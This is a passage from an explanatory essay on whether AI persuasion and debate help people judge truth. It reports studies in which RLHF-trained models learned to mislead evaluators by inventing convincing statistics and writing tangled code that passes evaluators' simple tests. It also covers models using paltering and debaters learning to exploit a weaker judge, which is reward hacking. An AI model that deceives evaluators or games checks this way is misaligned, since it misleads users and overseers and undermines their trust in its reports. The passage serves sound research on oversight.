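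The difference between the two truth advantages could be due to chance, however, and if it is real, skill may not be the only reason for it. The human persuaders did worst when they argued for a false answer after choosing the true one themselves, winning only 26 percent of the time. They may have found it hard to argue for something they thought was wrong, which a language model does readily.

### Training a model to win approval

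Training can make a model better at winning people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, people rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict the ratings. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If people tend to approve of certain wrong answers, the training rewards those too.

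Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more misleading even when nobody intends it. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. The question-answering model also had to argue for its answers. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

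After training, the share of the models' output that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that was correct barely changed. People became much more likely to accept wrong answers. The reading model appears twice in the table because the researchers tried two sources of ratings.

| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Most that approval could raise confidence, before training | After training |
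|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% | 61% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 68% | 59% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 77% | 68% |

The figures in the last two columns come from applying the likelihood ratio to even odds and assuming that people accepted every correct answer. People surely didn't, so the real figures would be lower. The acceptance rates come only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and those questions were probably harder than average.

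Evaluators' comments suggest that the trained reading model misled them because training had made its flaws harder to notice. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it defended one answer throughout, invented more convincing statistics, and made subtler causal mistakes.

The programming model learned to pass the checks evaluators usually ran. In a pilot study, evaluators had relied mostly on a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest ones. After training, its programs were more tangled and harder to read, and they often passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27 percent of the full set, compared with 58 percent for the untrained model's program.

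These models were small and are now old, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors. But the evaluators didn't become careless after the models were trained. They still used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and they spent slightly longer than before on the programs. The problem was what the training rewarded, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

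In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80 percent of a model's responses after RLHF, which the paper describes as a 48 percent increase. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the model also produced more unverified claims, vague wording, empty rhetoric and paltering (using true statements to mislead). Political chatbots had likewise become a little less accurate when their conversations were optimized directly for persuasion.

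### Persuasive debaters on both sides

More persuasive models made people better judges in another experiment, in which two models argued against each other. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same reading test as Wen and colleagues, this time about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge hadn't read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in it.

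For comparison, other judges questioned a single model, called a consultant, that argued for the right or the wrong answer. The consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater, so that judges saw the same amount of text in both formats.

| Judge | Right without help | Right with one consultant | Right with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

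The researchers then made the models more persuasive by having them write up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. Judges chose the right answer more often when debaters were more persuasive, but less often when consultants were. Most of this evidence comes from language models acting as judges. In a smaller experiment, human judges were less accurate when weaker models debated, but those debates also used different questions.

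The judges' mistakes suggest why the opponent matters. In 74 percent of the errors with a consultant, the judge failed to get important evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. An opponent would have a reason to supply it. If a chatbot told a Millbrook resident that fines had more than doubled since the new limit, an opposing chatbot could point out that the council doesn't keep the money. In 67 percent of the errors in debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, and a more capable debater would presumably choose better ones.

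In the skill model, a more persuasive consultant has a higher *d*, so its wins are less informative. Two copies of the same debater are equally skilled, so *d* stays at zero however persuasive they become, and the result depends on *b*.

Khan and colleagues also found that the advantage of having the right answer grew with skill. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which

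P(debater 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two debaters' ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. They gave each debater one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones, and the difference was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. In these debates, then, *b* grew with skill, contrary to the assumption in the illustration.

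If human judges choose the right answer in 88 percent of debates between equal opponents, the right side wins about 7.3 times as often as the wrong side, a far higher ratio than any in the quiz. For a consultant, 78 percent accuracy implies a ratio between about 2.3 and 3.5, depending on how often judges accepted the consultant's wrong answers.

The results of Wen and colleagues and those of Khan and colleagues don't conflict, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of an opponent, because the experiments differed in other ways. Wen and colleagues trained their models and gave readers the passage but little time. Khan and colleagues selected among finished arguments and gave judges only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues' comparison of debaters with consultants is better evidence of that effect, because it used the same questions and the same kind of model for both.

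### Debates without a text to quote

Debate has helped less when judges have no verified quotations. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The share of people choosing the true statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among those who read a debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among those who got only one side's case.

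If the 57.6 percent is accurate, a win in such a debate has a likelihood ratio of 1.36 and should raise confidence in the winning case from 50 to 58 percent. Even that increase is uncertain, because the percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, too few to show that 57.6 percent is better than guessing. The debate group also started below 50 percent, so its score would have risen if people had merely become unsure and guessed.

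Results with language models as judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, but that could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) is more favourable to debate, reporting that it beat a single consultant with all five types of judge tested.

Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. In a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Carro and colleagues mention, training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on math problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with standard training on an AI's feedback. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.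 Both experiments used AI feedback, so neither shows how debate training would affect human judges.

### What would make a win more informative

Accuracy rules should help most when a bad case depends on invented facts, as with conspiracy theories, where the truth constraint weakened arguments for the theories but not arguments against them. Khan and colleagues found that language model judges were less accurate when debaters couldn't show verified quotations, and most accurate when the judges saw only the quotations, without any arguments. An opponent is still useful under such rules, because true statements can mislead. On a moral question, a rule could forbid false predictions about whether an uncle will be grateful, but it couldn't settle how much a promise matters.

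When a model argues against a person, making both write at the same length and speed should bring *d* closer to zero. Expert debaters did as well as a model once it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. In the quiz experiment, GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as people's, and Jones and colleagues didn't test it at equal length, so some of its advantage may have come from writing more. Khan and colleagues limited length partly because language models judging debates preferred longer arguments even when those arguments were worse. These limits would be easy to apply to moral debates, but none of these experiments shows whether better moral arguments would then win more often.

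The evidence that more time would help is indirect. Readers without a time limit supplied the answer key for the reading test, so people can evidently find those answers if they have the passage and enough time. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit. Khan and colleagues let human judges question the debaters in some debates, and this didn't improve the judges' accuracy. Judges may need time to look things up more than they need another conversation. For a moral question, extra time would help them check the factual premises and think of objections, but no passage would contain the answer.

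Feedback on whether advisers were right helps people learn which ones to trust. In one of the quiz experiments, a model argued for a false answer to a question that people had confidently got right. It persuaded 67 percent of those who had learned that it was right in all four earlier conversations, but only 21 percent of those who had learned that it was wrong in all four. Without feedback, its record made no detectable difference. Feedback therefore makes a win more informative only if a persuader's past accuracy predicts whether it is right this time, and a dishonest persuader could build up a good record before misleading people.

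Moral questions allow no such feedback, and researchers can't calculate a likelihood ratio for whether the winning conclusion is true. They could still calculate one for argument quality if independent judges scored the arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest telling human judges that, in earlier debates, the models won more often on the side where their arguments got lower ratings. If the same pattern held with human judges, a win could be slight evidence against the quality of the winning argument.

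If a model persuades people equally often of either of two opposing moral answers, its likelihood ratio is 1 whichever answer is right, so a win should not change an outsider's confidence.
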